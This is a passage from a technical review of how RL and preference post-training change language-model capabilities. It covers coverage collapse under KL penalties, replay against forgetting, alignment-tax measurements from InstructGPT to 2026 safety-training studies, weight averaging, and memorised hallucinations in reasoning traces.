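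According to the theorem, a policy that ends up within ε of the maximum reward and stays there must first pass through a point where its coverage is exponential in 1/√ε. The number of gradient steps grows at least in proportion to that coverage. If the constant in the exponent were 1, coverage at the worst point would be about 22,000 tries for ε = 0.01 and 5 × 10¹³ for ε = 0.001. The problem is therefore worst when the developer wants a nearly perfect policy.

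An example with three kinds of response shows how the best response can lose probability. Response A has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2. Response B has a reward of 0.99 and a probability of 0.6. A million responses with a reward of 0 share the remaining 0.2, so the average reward is 0.794. Plain gradients, as in the earlier four-response example, raise A's logit at a rate of 0.2 × 0.206 = 0.041 and B's at 0.6 × 0.196 = 0.118. A softmax probability falls whenever its logit rises more slowly than the policy's average logit, which here rises at 0.079. A's probability therefore falls even though A has the highest reward.

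The decline then reinforces itself, because A's gradient shrinks as A becomes less probable. After 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.2, the average reward has risen to almost 0.99, while A's probability has dropped from 20 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. The decline eventually reverses, but only after A's probability has fallen below 10⁻²⁰. If B earned 0.9 instead of 0.99, A's probability would fall no lower than about 11 per cent. A's probability falls further when the runner-up's reward is closer to the best response's. Exact mirror descent avoids the problem because its multiplier depends only on a response's reward.

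### Why a penalty for leaving the base model acts too late

A fixed KL penalty can fail to prevent this, even though A was common in the base model. The penalty in effect adds β · ln(π₀/π) to the reward of a response that has become rarer. With β = 0.001, the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives A more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but after the same 10,000 steps, A's probability is only about 0.09 per cent. By then the penalty adds just 0.005 to A's reward, and the gradient multiplies that bonus by A's tiny probability.

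A much stronger penalty would act in time, but it would also stop the model from learning. With β = 1, the worthless responses would keep about 8 per cent of the probability at the optimum, and B would remain almost three times as likely as A. Huang and colleagues show that for the policy to get within ε of the best reward, β can be at most on the order of ε. A penalty this weak has a noticeable effect only after coverage has become exponentially bad. They add that online versions of DPO have the same weakness if they keep the base model as their reference, since their objective has the same solution.

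### Resetting the anchor

The remedy in the same paper is to use a strong penalty and move its reference. The algorithm, approximate policy mirror descent, nearly completes each mirror-descent step before resetting the reference. With a step size of η = 1 (equivalent to β = 1), the target for each round is the current probabilities multiplied by e for A, e^0.99 for B and 1 for each worthless response, then rescaled. The ratio of A to B rises by about 1 per cent per round. A overtakes B after 110 rounds and is a hundred times as likely as B after about 570.

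Each round still uses ordinary gradient steps, but they work better here because the strong penalty keeps every intermediate policy close to both the reference and the target, so the best response never becomes rare enough for its gradient to vanish. Small improvements then accumulate over the resets. For a base model with a coverage of 6, a step size of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the theorem requires 249 rounds. In a simulation on a modified version of the construction, a simplified PPO with a reset every 100 steps improved steadily, while REINFORCE plateaued for a long time.

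Huang and colleagues prove that, for models that adjust a linear layer on fixed features, the total number of gradient steps grows roughly as 1/ε³ rather than exponentially. Common recipes, even those that keep a penalty, take only one to four gradient steps per batch, usually too few to solve the penalised problem.

The guarantee covers only the best responses to the training prompts. When a model is trained on mathematics, the guarantee doesn't cover its ability to translate, or any other ability that the reward doesn't measure. Resetting the anchor also removes the little protection that a fixed anchor gave those abilities.

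Coverage collapse also doesn't explain every loss on the trained task. If rewards are only 0 or 1, the probability of a best response to a prompt equals the expected reward. Small exact gradient steps on that prompt alone don't lower the expected reward, so they don't lower the total probability of a correct answer, though one correct answer may become less likely as another becomes more likely. Runs with 0-or-1 rewards still lose coverage, so there must be other causes, such as shared weights and sampling noise.

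### Forgetting while the dataset stays the same

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of loss. In GRPO, a group of responses that are all correct or all wrong produces no gradient, because every response's reward equals the group's average. The prompts that affect training therefore change as the model changes, even if the developer samples uniformly from a fixed dataset. If the model solves a prompt 5 per cent of the time, a group of eight responses has a 34 per cent chance of including at least one correct response. If other updates push the success rate down to 0.1 per cent, that chance drops to 0.8 per cent, and the model rarely gets an opportunity to relearn the solution.

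To separate this effect from the rest of RL, the group saved the successful responses from GRPO runs and used them for SFT. They trained one copy of the base model on the responses in the order RL had produced them, and another on the same responses in random order. Both runs used the same settings and a single pass through the data. The tasks were mathematics, coding and Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying. The models had 1.7 or 3 billion parameters.

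Shen and colleagues measured each prompt's *attained gain*, which is how far its success rate rose from the start to its best checkpoint, and its *unrecovered loss*, which is how far the rate has fallen since. A prompt that goes from 10 to 70 per cent and ends at 40 has an attained gain of 60 points and an unrecovered loss of 30. Averaged over prompts, attained gain minus unrecovered loss is the overall change in accuracy. Because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, the group used half of the sampled responses to select the best checkpoint and the other half to measure the success rate there.

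Training in the original order gave both a higher attained gain and a higher unrecovered loss than training in shuffled order in all six combinations of task and model. Final accuracy was lower in four combinations, and pass@64 was lower in five. For the Llama model on coding, the original order gave an unrecovered loss of 12.4 points and a pass@64 of 71.2 per cent, compared with 4.3 points and 77.6 per cent in shuffled order.

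Since only the order differed, this is good evidence that the order in which RL produces data causes forgetting by itself. The pattern persisted when the researchers added back correct responses from groups that had no wrong ones, so the loss of mastered prompts from training is not the only cause. The size of the effect may not carry over to RL, however, because the SFT runs used a learning rate at least ten times that of the RL runs that supplied the data.

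### Replaying old successes

Shuffling isn't possible during RL, because future responses don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored correct responses during training and mixed some into later updates. The replay term raises the log-probability of these responses, with a weight of 0.1 relative to the GRPO objective. When choosing which responses to replay, they favoured prompts with a low recent success rate and avoided repeating a prompt too soon.

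The clearest case is Qwen3-8B-Base, a raw pretrained model, on mathematics. Standard GRPO reached an attained gain of 28.2 points but had an unrecovered loss of 17.5, so more than half of the gain was gone by the end. With replay the attained gain was only 22.1 points, but the unrecovered loss was 4.5, and final accuracy was 6.9 points higher. Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings and raised pass@64 in all eight. Five of the settings show the range of results, in per cent:

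| Task and model | Pass@1: base | RL | RL + replay | Pass@64: base | RL | RL + replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3 8B | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Maths, Llama 3.2 3B | 12.3 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| Knights and Knaves, Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5 | 93.4 | 96.6 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Cryptarithm, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.4 | 31.8 | 58.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 |

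These scores come from problems held out of training. On the training problems, unrecovered loss also grew in mathematics but stayed small in coding.

Cryptarithm, a puzzle in which letters stand for digits in a sum, is the one setting where replay did not reduce unrecovered loss. Standard RL had lost only 0.2 points, but mainly because it stopped learning within about 150 steps. Its pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8 per cent, so the model solved each test puzzle either almost always or almost never. On the training puzzles, almost no groups still contained both correct and wrong responses, so almost no gradient remained. Replay kept some solutions from becoming too unlikely to sample, and accuracy continued to rise.

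Restoring the gradient without replaying correct solutions works less well. One variant for coding compared each new response's reward with the average of the last 64 or 128 rewards for its prompt, so a group of eight wrong responses could still produce an update. Attained gain was at least as high as with replay, but unrecovered loss was much greater. The variant discourages new mistakes but keeps no record of the correct solution.

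Replay processes extra stored responses at every step, so it uses more compute than training without replay for the same number of steps. It can preserve only what the model happened to sample during the run, which may be why pass@64 with replay ended between 1 and 3 points below the base model in all six mathematics and coding settings.

Shen and colleagues got mixed results from a KL penalty with a fixed anchor, which they tried at β = 0.001 and 0.01. On coding, where the base model already solved most problems within 64 tries, the stronger penalty preserved most of that coverage but sharply reduced the gain from training. On mathematics, both penalties reduced the gain and still left a larger unrecovered loss than replay did. At three to six times the usual learning rate, standard GRPO collapsed. The KL penalty did not consistently prevent this, while runs with replay stayed stable.

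A penalty for diverging from the base model can't protect skills that the base model lacked. Suppose RL raises the success rate on a problem from 5 to 80 per cent, and later updates bring it back to 5. The KL from the base model can then be zero on that prompt, even though the model has lost everything it learned about the problem.

### Penalising only changes among correct answers

A penalty on the full distribution also resists changes that the developer wants. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this precise by splitting forward KL into three parts. If the base model is correct with probability p₀, then KL(π₀ || π) is the sum of

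- the KL between the two models' success rates,
- p₀ times the KL between their distributions over correct responses, and
- (1 − p₀) times the KL between their distributions over wrong responses.

Only the middle part concerns the variety of correct answers. The first part penalises the model for becoming more accurate, and the last penalises it for making different mistakes.

As a result, any full KL penalty keeps the best achievable accuracy below 100 per cent if the base model sometimes errs. With reverse KL, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). With forward KL, the optimal accuracy is

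( 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βp₀ ) ) / 2.

If a base model is right half the time, a KL penalty with coefficient β = 1 limits its accuracy after training to 73 per cent under reverse KL and 71 per cent under forward KL. At β = 0.01, the forward limit is 99.5 per cent and the reverse limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ short of 100 per cent. The usual reverse-KL penalty has a small coefficient, so this limit matters little and slow learning is a greater obstacle.

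An alternative, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), keeps only the KL between the current and reference models' distributions over correct responses. Its optimum is the base model conditioned on answering correctly. In practice, the method raises the log-probability of correct responses stored from the reference model and lowers the log-probability of those sampled from the current model. When the two distributions match, these effects cancel on average.

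Taken literally, this penalty does nothing to preserve accuracy. A model could go from 90 per cent correct to 1 per cent without any penalty if its remaining correct responses kept their old proportions. The practical version partly corrects this by accident. If none of the current model's eight responses to a prompt is correct, the method has nothing to lower and only imitates the stored correct responses. This happened in 16 per cent of groups for the smallest model tested and 3 per cent for the largest.

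The main experiment trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat. The reference was the model at the end of the mathematics stage. During the chat stage, every penalty used at most 512 stored mathematics prompts and no chat prompts. The table gives average accuracy (%) on three mathematics tests and the reward model's score for chat.

| Method in the chat stage | 0.6B: maths | Chat | 1.7B: maths | Chat | 4B: maths | Chat |
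|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No KL | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Imitation of correct responses | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

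CoKL retained about as much mathematics as the other two methods that used stored responses, and its chat score was slightly higher on all three models. Most of the benefit therefore comes from rehearsing mathematics with stored solutions, and the exact form of the penalty adds little. Adding a term that directly penalised falling accuracy on the mathematics prompts did not consistently improve retention, and it lowered the chat scores. Full reverse KL did badly on the largest model, but this is weak evidence against reverse KL in general because its coefficient of 0.001 was tuned only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

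### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Falling coverage is central to a dispute about what RL does to reasoning. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that RL-trained models solve more problems than their base models when given one try per problem, but fewer when given many. On this view, RL mostly makes solutions the model already had more likely. *ProRL* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from a much longer run with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in every sampled try.

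In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) trace a different problem to the objective itself. The exact formula for the optimum supports this. With a small β, slight differences in reward make one answer dominate, and even with equal rewards, rare correct answers stay rare relative to common ones. This explains why answers become less varied, but not why pass@64 falls on the trained prompts. Nearly every response is correct at the optimum, so a run that loses coverage on those prompts has not reached it.

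Shen and colleagues found both patterns with standard GRPO. It lowered pass@64 by 6 to 18 points in all six mathematics and coding settings, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but raised it on Knights and Knaves and Cryptarithm, two puzzles that the base models rarely solved. The group chose Knights and Knaves partly because it is unlikely to appear in pretraining data, but no experiment has yet shown whether the unfamiliarity of the task explains the difference.

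Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, which complicates the comparison. The Knights and Knaves test has equal numbers of puzzles with three to seven people, each of whom is either truthful or a liar. Blind guessing would solve 4.8 per cent of the puzzles in one try and 78 per cent in 64. The base model scored 6.5 and 76.4 per cent, so its high pass@64 is not evidence that it could solve the puzzles by reasoning. A rise to 93 per cent in one try is in practice a new ability, even though repeated sampling could already produce correct answers.

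The choice of k can also decide whether RL counts as adding abilities or as sharpening existing ones. If the base model had solved every Cryptarithm puzzle with a probability of 0.4 per cent on each try, its pass@64 would have been about 23 per cent, close to the measured 22.4, and its pass@1,000 would have been 98 per cent. RL would then seem to add abilities at 64 tries but only sharpen them at 1,000. Huang and colleagues' theory treats the question as one of how much training RL needs. Their bound on the number of training steps grows in proportion to the base model's coverage, and they leave open when RL can do more than amplify what the base model already does.

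In mathematics and coding, replay kept most of the base model's coverage, and accuracy ended about as high as under standard RL or higher. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't require the decline in coverage that Yue and colleagues observed. But none of the six replay runs in these subjects raised pass@64 above the base model's level, so they provide no evidence that RL added abilities there.

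## Capability changes measured in alignment-trained models

Most of the experiments above trained a model on one narrow task with checkable answers. Developers of assistants train models more broadly, to follow instructions, satisfy human raters and refuse harmful requests. Researchers call the loss of general capability that comes with this training the alignment tax. Its size ranges from nothing measurable to more than a third of a benchmark score, and the strength of the KL penalty seems to explain little of that range.

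### InstructGPT's losses despite a KL penalty

OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 using SFT followed by PPO, with a per-token penalty (β = 0.02) on KL divergence from the SFT model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that this training lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks. The table gives few-shot results for the 175-billion-parameter models.

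| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO with KL penalty | The same, plus pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (% correct) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

In SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC, the model answers questions about a passage. In HellaSwag, it picks the most likely continuation of a text, and in RTE, it judges whether a passage supports a conclusion.

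Part of the drop may come from style. F1 measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the reply "It was Marie Curie" scores only 0.67, even though it is correct and raters may well prefer it. Style is a less likely explanation for the drop in translation scores, because the reference there is already a full sentence.

The figures also don't separate the effect of RL from that of SFT. The paper lists a supervised model that scored 65.9 on SQuADv2, but OpenAI had trained it on the demonstrations for 16 epochs. The RL runs started from a different model, trained for two epochs with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in, so the gap between 65.9 and the RL model's 52.0 isn't the effect of RL alone.

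The team then tried a stronger KL penalty on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They raised the coefficient β as high as 2, a hundred times the default, and measured KL from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and reward fell sharply. This is an unusually direct test of whether a KL penalty preserves pretrained abilities, because KL was measured from the pretrained model and the coefficient was varied independently. The failure fits the earlier argument about prompts, because the penalty compared the two models on the kind of requests customers send, more than half of which were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and not on passages followed by exam questions.

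What did work was ordinary pretraining text. The team added the term

γ · E[ ln π(x) ]

to the objective, with x drawn from GPT-3's training data and γ = 27.8. Maximising this term is the same as minimising KL(pretraining text || policy), because the two differ only by the entropy of the text, which training can't change. So the remedy was also a KL penalty, but a forward one, and it covered the broad range of text from which the model had learned its abilities. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a γ of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP.

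OpenAI mixed in eight pretraining examples for every RL response, which doubled the training time and only partly restored the lost performance. Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under PPO, and adding pretraining data raised it only to 15.2. When OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell below GPT-3's again.

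Mixing pretraining data into PPO training can preserve a model's faults as well as its abilities. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, plain PPO raised the smallest model's share of true answers from 31 to 55 per cent. With pretraining data mixed in, the share was 30 per cent.

The ordinary KL penalty was still useful when pretraining data was mixed into training. Human raters rated models poorly when the KL coefficient β was 0 or 2, and preferred models trained with β around 0.01 to 0.02.

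### Larger models and smaller losses

In the same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported a more encouraging result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. After RLHF, the small models did worse on standard language benchmarks. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed level when it did. They warn that studying only small models could therefore be misleading.

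The KL penalty contributed little to this. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001, and the KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1. On the scale of their reward model, a difference of 0.1 predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring response 52.5 per cent of the time. They suspect that the penalty was unnecessary.

Size alone doesn't fully explain the results either, because the InstructGPT results show no such trend. On SQuADv2 with worked examples, PPO lowered GPT-3's score by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. The losses in translation at those sizes were 9.7, 5.5 and 13.4. Anthropic used different benchmarks, and its multiple-choice format, which lists the options in the prompt, tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Its feedback data also came mostly from conversations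 with 52-billion-parameter models, so it suited the larger models better.

One benchmark broke the pattern. The two largest models improved on everything except TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts.

Bai and colleagues also ran RLHF on models that had already trained on Python code. At 52 billion parameters, RLHF raised pass@k on programming problems for every k up to 100, with the best sampling settings chosen for each model. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found that pass@64 fell when the reward came from checking answers. But putting a few code examples in the prompt of the model without RLHF helped slightly more than RLHF did, so the gain from RLHF probably came from using existing skill better.

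### Released models before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the raw pretrained model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The averages were 73.7 and 74.0 per cent, and OpenAI concluded that post-training doesn't substantially alter capability. Individual exams moved a good deal more:

| Exam | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7 | 63.3 |
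| GRE, quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 |
| LSAT | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| AP Art History | 72.5 | 66.2 |
| SAT, writing | 90.9 | 84.1 |

Some of this is noise. The two GRE scores are consistent with a 40-question test, on which a ten-point gain is four more correct answers. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found a consistent loss across 14 medical datasets, on which the raw model scored 3 to 5 per cent higher than the released one. An unchanged exam average therefore didn't rule out a loss in a particular field.

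Results from OpenAI's earlier models suggest that some of the capability loss from alignment training occurs before RL begins. *GPT-Fathom* (2023) finds that SFT improved the original GPT-3 on most benchmarks but made a stronger model, code-davinci-002, slightly worse on most non-coding benchmarks. After RLHF, the model's scores were level with code-davinci-002's or slightly below them.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of RLHF, let alone that of its KL penalty. As *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) explains for Meta's models, the difference between a released base model and its instruct version reflects instruction tuning, safety filtering and output-format training as well as RLHF, and Meta doesn't release the intermediate checkpoints. Raw pretrained models also don't reliably follow chat formats, so a prompt that suits one version can handicap the other. OpenAI left free-response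 questions out of its comparison for a similar reason.

### Counting the questions that change

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) tracks individual questions to catch losses that an average hides. It defines forgetting as the share of questions that a model answers correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, and backward transfer as the share that goes from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting, so a model that rises from 70 to 72 per cent may have lost 1 point and gained 3, or lost 15 and gained 17. This matters for factual knowledge because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

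Most such tests are multiple-choice, and a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one after it. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses then account for (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. They estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after),

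and subtract it from the raw count. The correction for changes from wrong to right is the same. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 per cent and no question goes from wrong to right, raw forgetting is 10 points and the formula removes 2. (The paper gives the corrected figure as about 6, but its formula gives 8.)

This correction is usually too small. If training doesn't change a model that scores 80 per cent on four-option questions, the same assumption implies that it knows 73.3 per cent of the answers and guesses the other 26.7 per cent. If it makes new guesses when retested, 5 per cent of all questions go from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, leaving 3.7 points that are wrongly counted as forgetting. It subtracts too little because it uses the failure rate over all questions, 20 per cent, while a model that is guessing fails 75 per cent of the time.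 With four options, this error can reach 4.7 points for an unchanged model.

The study sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, which adds more spurious changes. If an unchanged model gets a question right 70 per cent of the time, two tests will show a change from right to wrong 21 per cent of the time. Both problems inflate the measured losses and gains, so the paper's findings of low forgetting are more secure, but small differences between subjects are less reliable.

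Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a training stage. They used 12 benchmarks, which they divided into nine subject groups.

| Type of training | Examples | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or maths | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | Low to moderate in all subjects | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Low to moderate, highest in culture and knowledge | Moderate, highest in maths |
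| Reasoning training of a raw pretrained model | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 distillations | Mostly low, moderate in knowledge, large in culture | Large in maths and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruct model, little data | s1.1, LIMO | Low | Low |
| Reasoning training of an instruct model, much data | OpenThinker, OpenCodeReasoner | Varies | Varies |

Larger models generally forgot less. For instruct models trained on a lot of data, the breadth of that data seemed to matter. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mix, gained more and lost less than the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained mainly on code. Losses were concentrated in culture and factual knowledge, which fits Anthropic's exception for TriviaQA. Training that rewards reasoning or helpfulness does little to reinforce recall of obscure facts, and a gain in mathematics can easily outweigh the loss in an average.

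Many of the wrong answers don't mean that the model lost knowledge. In individual responses, some coding models put the answer inside a Python program, and others gave a number where the test required a letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, the worst exception among the reasoning models trained from a raw pretrained model, sometimes produced random text in several languages. Many of the gains likewise came from following the test's instructions better.

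Harmon and colleagues grouped RL and SFT together because the two showed similar patterns of loss and gain. This seems to conflict with the controlled experiments, where RL caused far less forgetting, but it is weak evidence against them because the released models differ in training data and duration. Intellect-2, which was trained with RL from an instruct model, showed almost no forgetting, but it also gained almost nothing on the mathematics it was trained for.

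### Preference and safety training in 2026

In more recent studies, researchers train their own models, so the starting point and the data are known. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, ran DPO with β = 0.1 on instruction-tuned models, using the human preferences that Anthropic published in 2022. They tracked the average score on five benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following, science questions, coding and mathematics. Training for helpfulness lowered the average by 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training for harmlessness lowered it by 5.4 and 1.5 points, respectively.

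After helpfulness training, Llama's scores fell by 9.9 points on instruction following and 8.6 on grade-school mathematics, but by only 2.6 on MMLU. Testing on MMLU alone would have missed most of the decline.

Three further results bear on the role of the penalty:

- With β between 0.01 and 0.5, a higher value generally preserved more capability and reduced what the model learned from the preferences. So the penalty does help, at a price.
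- A random 5 per cent of the helpfulness data, with the same β, gave Llama 84 per cent of the improvement on held-out preferences for 39 per cent of the tax. That run took about 50 gradient steps instead of about 1,000.
- The group also divided the data into five equal parts by how strongly the base model already favoured one response of each pair. Training on the part with the weakest preferences cost 0.1 points, and training on the part with the strongest cost 3.5.

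The same coefficient therefore went with a negligible or a substantial tax, depending on the examples and the length of training. Kim and colleagues use this to filter data. Their method also avoids pairs whose responses differ greatly in length or that resemble general-purpose data. Llama lost only 0.9 points when trained on the best 5 per cent by these criteria, and its preferences improved more than with the full dataset. They tuned the filter on held-out questions from the same benchmarks, though, so the loss on other abilities may be larger.

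Safety training can cause larger capability losses. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same two instruct models on 10,000 safety examples with SFT, DPO or both in sequence. The table shows Llama after both stages, along with four attempts to reduce the capability loss. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, IFEval measures instruction following and SimpleQA consists of hard factual questions.

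| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 0.3 |
| With weight averaging | 83.3 | 62.1 | 70.2 | 1.0 |
| With general data | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 4.1 |
| With LoRA | 99.9 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 0.1 |
| With gradient projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 3.3 |

MMLU scores again barely changed, while instruction following fell sharply. Some of the drop in SimpleQA may come from refusals rather than forgotten facts, since the score counts only correct answers.

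DPO's implicit KL penalty didn't guarantee that it preserved more capability than SFT. Used alone on Llama, the two reached almost the same StrongReject score, 97.7 for DPO and 97.3 for SFT, but IFEval fell to 41.2 under DPO and only to 57.1 under SFT. On Qwen, DPO preserved more, with an IFEval score of 63.2 against 57.3, but it also taught the model much less, raising StrongReject only to 63.6, compared with 90.5 under SFT. The two methods differ in more than the penalty, so these comparisons don't measure its effect.

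LoRA did worst on the old abilities. It leaves the original weights untouched and trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. This restricts the form of the weight change but doesn't limit how much the model's behaviour changes.

The gradient projection is Sun and colleagues' own method. Every few steps, they compute the gradients of the loss on two small sets of general data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. They then subtract from each safety gradient the part that lies along those two gradients. In the two-weight model from earlier, this would turn the damaging update (1, 1) into (1.2, 0.6), which leaves the other prompts unchanged. The method protects only abilities that the general data represents, and only when the steps are small. When they used only the helpfulness set in a DPO run on Qwen, the SimpleQA score still fell from 3.3 to 1.9.

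The headline average overstates the method's advantage because it averages percentage changes across ten benchmarks, which gives heavy weight to tests with very low starting scores. On Llama, the method leads ordinary safety training by 13.2 points on this average. The 3-point difference in SimpleQA scores alone contributes 15.8 points, more than the entire lead. The improvement on IFEval, from 43 to 58, is better evidence of an advantage.

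Both groups worked with ordinary instruct models, so their results don't establish how much capability safety training removes from a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Such a model might lose more if its safety examples are short refusals, because it could learn to shorten its reasoning on other prompts too. Llama's 8.6-point loss on grade-school mathematics shows that performance on multi-step problems can fall, but that loss came from training for helpfulness, not safety.

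### Averaging the weights

A cheaper remedy needs no old data and no further training. Developers take the weights from before and after alignment and average them:

new weights = α · base + (1 − α) · tuned.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared a wide range of remedies and found that averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF was particularly effective. They also developed a version that uses a different averaging ratio, α, for each part of the network, chosen to maximize alignment reward while keeping the average α fixed. Their main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, and the results held on Mistral-7B. They attribute the benefit to more diverse features in the averaged model.

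The local approximation described earlier suggests another reason. Near the base model, KL grows with the square of the distance, so moving half as far keeps about half the reward gain with a quarter of the KL. If the base model is near its best on an old ability, moving half as far should also reduce the loss in that ability to about a quarter.

Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On Llama, the averaged model kept 62 per cent of the improvement on StrongReject but only 22 per cent of the loss on IFEval. On Qwen, the figures were 56 and 31 per cent. Averaging thus recovered most of the lost capability but gave up about 40 per cent of the safety gain.

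Harmon and colleagues had less success when they averaged three post-trained models with their starting checkpoints. Adding even a small share of the earlier weights worsened the performance of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and severely worsened that of OpenThinker3-7B. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The researchers suspect that post-training had moved these weights further than is usual in studies of averaging. If so, the quadratic approximation no longer holds between the two checkpoints, and the midpoint between two good models may perform badly.

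## What happens to dispositions

A model can keep all its skills but use them differently. It may guess where it used to admit ignorance, or give one kind of answer where it used to give many. These tendencies often depend on a few words, so they can change with little increase in KL. Suppose a model replies "I don't know" to a question 40 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning cuts this to 10 per cent. If nothing else changes, the reverse KL is 0.23 nats. Unnoticeable shifts in wording can add up to more than that over a long answer. If the tendency shows only on rare prompts, changing it barely raises the average KL, as calculated earlier.

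Dispositions also differ from skills in that developers want to change some of them. A raw pretrained model does not reliably refuse harmful requests, and safety training is meant to change that. A KL penalty does not distinguish between tendencies worth keeping and tendencies worth changing. It works against safety training if it is anchored to the raw model, but helps preserve the effects of that training if it is anchored to the safety-trained model.

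### Reinforced falsehoods

In most RL recipes for reasoning models, only the final answer determines the reward. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a model reasons that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this and then answers the question correctly, the update also makes the false statement more likely.

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models retain such falsehoods. They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families with GRPO on 3,609 questions. The questions came from either TriviaQA or QuALITY, a set of articles and stories that the models had first studied in extra pretraining. For each question that produced both right and wrong answers, they used GPT-4.1-mini to look for a false statement in the reasoning of a correct response, then to write a multiple-choice question with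 that statement and three other plausible options. The memorisation score is how much more often later checkpoints pick the false statement than did the last checkpoint before the model trained on it.

The score averaged 4.83 points. It was 0.17 for false statements about questions the models never trained on, so a general sharpening of the models' answers doesn't explain the rise. Retracting statements didn't help, since the scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points on any model. The falsehoods also didn't fade during a second pass through the data.

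Memorisation was strongest on hard questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO's scaling of rewards causes this. If only one of eight responses is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.6, but if seven are correct, each gets 0.4. GRPO therefore reinforces rare correct responses most strongly, along with any false statements they contain.

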